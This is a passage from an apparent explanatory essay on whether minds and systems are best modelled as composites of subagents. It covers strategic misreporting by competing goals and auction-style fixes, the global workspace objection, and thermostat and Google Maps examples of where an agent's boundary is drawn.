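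Strategic goals would also cause trouble for a simple central rule. In moridinamael's program, the goals report the values they actually compute. Suppose one goal's favourite move is worth 6 and another's is worth 4. With honest reports, the first goal wins. If the second goal could plan, it might report 10, and the dot would make the less valuable move. Economists have found that auctions can discourage this by making the highest bidder pay the second-highest bid. Under a similar rule, a goal that bid 10 for a move worth 4 would have to give up 6, perhaps in later influence, and would end up worse off.

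A brain would need some safeguard of this kind if its drives could plan, but not if they just got stronger as the body's needs grew. So making the parts more strategic may make the whole less strategic unless the rule that combines them improves too.

### One planner or several?

A commenter discussing Kulveit's proposal objected that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. The commenter thought the idea wasn't very useful and had always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, who have known about it since Minsky.

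Earlier in the exchange, Kulveit said that a human mind can reasonably be modelled as a composite. He also pointed out that a larger agent needn't be more powerful than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has some agency, but not much. So his theory doesn't need an inner boss in charge of less capable agents. But this doesn't answer the commenter's main complaint, because modelling something as a composite is only worthwhile if it improves our predictions.

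A commenter in a later discussion, who had spent about two decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, gave a more specific reason for doubt. They thought complex planning requires the "global workspace", a network of closely connected brain areas that shares information widely and can work on only one plan at a time. On this view, goals compete in parallel for access to the workspace, but they don't scheme against one another, because scheming would take the whole system. The commenter called the evidence indirect but fairly consistent.

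Another participant in that discussion offered an apparent counterexample, in which one desire seemed to plan against another. They had been trying to save money but also wanted a pizza, and felt tempted to buy it quickly, before they could notice what it would cost.

The workspace view can explain this without a part that plots. Buying things quickly may have felt better in the past and so become a habit, or the whole person may have briefly planned how to get the pizza and then forgotten doing so. Either way, the strategy serves the goal without any subagent having planned it. A test could use a shop where the fast checkout displays the total in huge figures and the slow one hides it. A subagent that planned ahead would favour the slow checkout, whereas a habit of hurrying would lead to the fast one.

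Others in the discussion felt sure that some of their drives vote at the same time. One supporter of the workspace view did not object to this, but doubted that the voting involves much prediction or planning. This view is fairly close to a mind with many governors and one planner that they compete to use.

### A thermostat on a website

What a part is connected to matters, as well as what it can do. A commenter on the Alignment Forum imagined a website where people type in their thermostat's state and read off whether the heater should be on. The site does the same calculation as a thermostat, but hardly anyone would call it an agent, even someone who calls a thermostat one, because it neither senses a room nor heats it.

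If a person checks the site every few minutes and switches the heater on and off as it advises, the room will stay near 20 °C. The website, the person and the heater together now use feedback to maintain a goal, although the site's calculation hasn't changed. Whether the website is part of an agent therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, as the argument about frames would suggest. Similarly, if someone cuts the humidity controller's connection to the dial, it will still calculate the right setting but will no longer control anything.

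The commenter compared the thermostat with Google Maps, which searches for the best route and can find a way around obstacles on its map. It plans much better than a thermostat, but most people think of it as a tool because it only displays directions. Suppose somebody connects it to a car with controllers that keep the car in its lane and at the right speed. The controllers only correct errors and do not plan, but they can steer the car along the route that Google Maps finds. Together, they can get the car to the airport when the usual road is closed.
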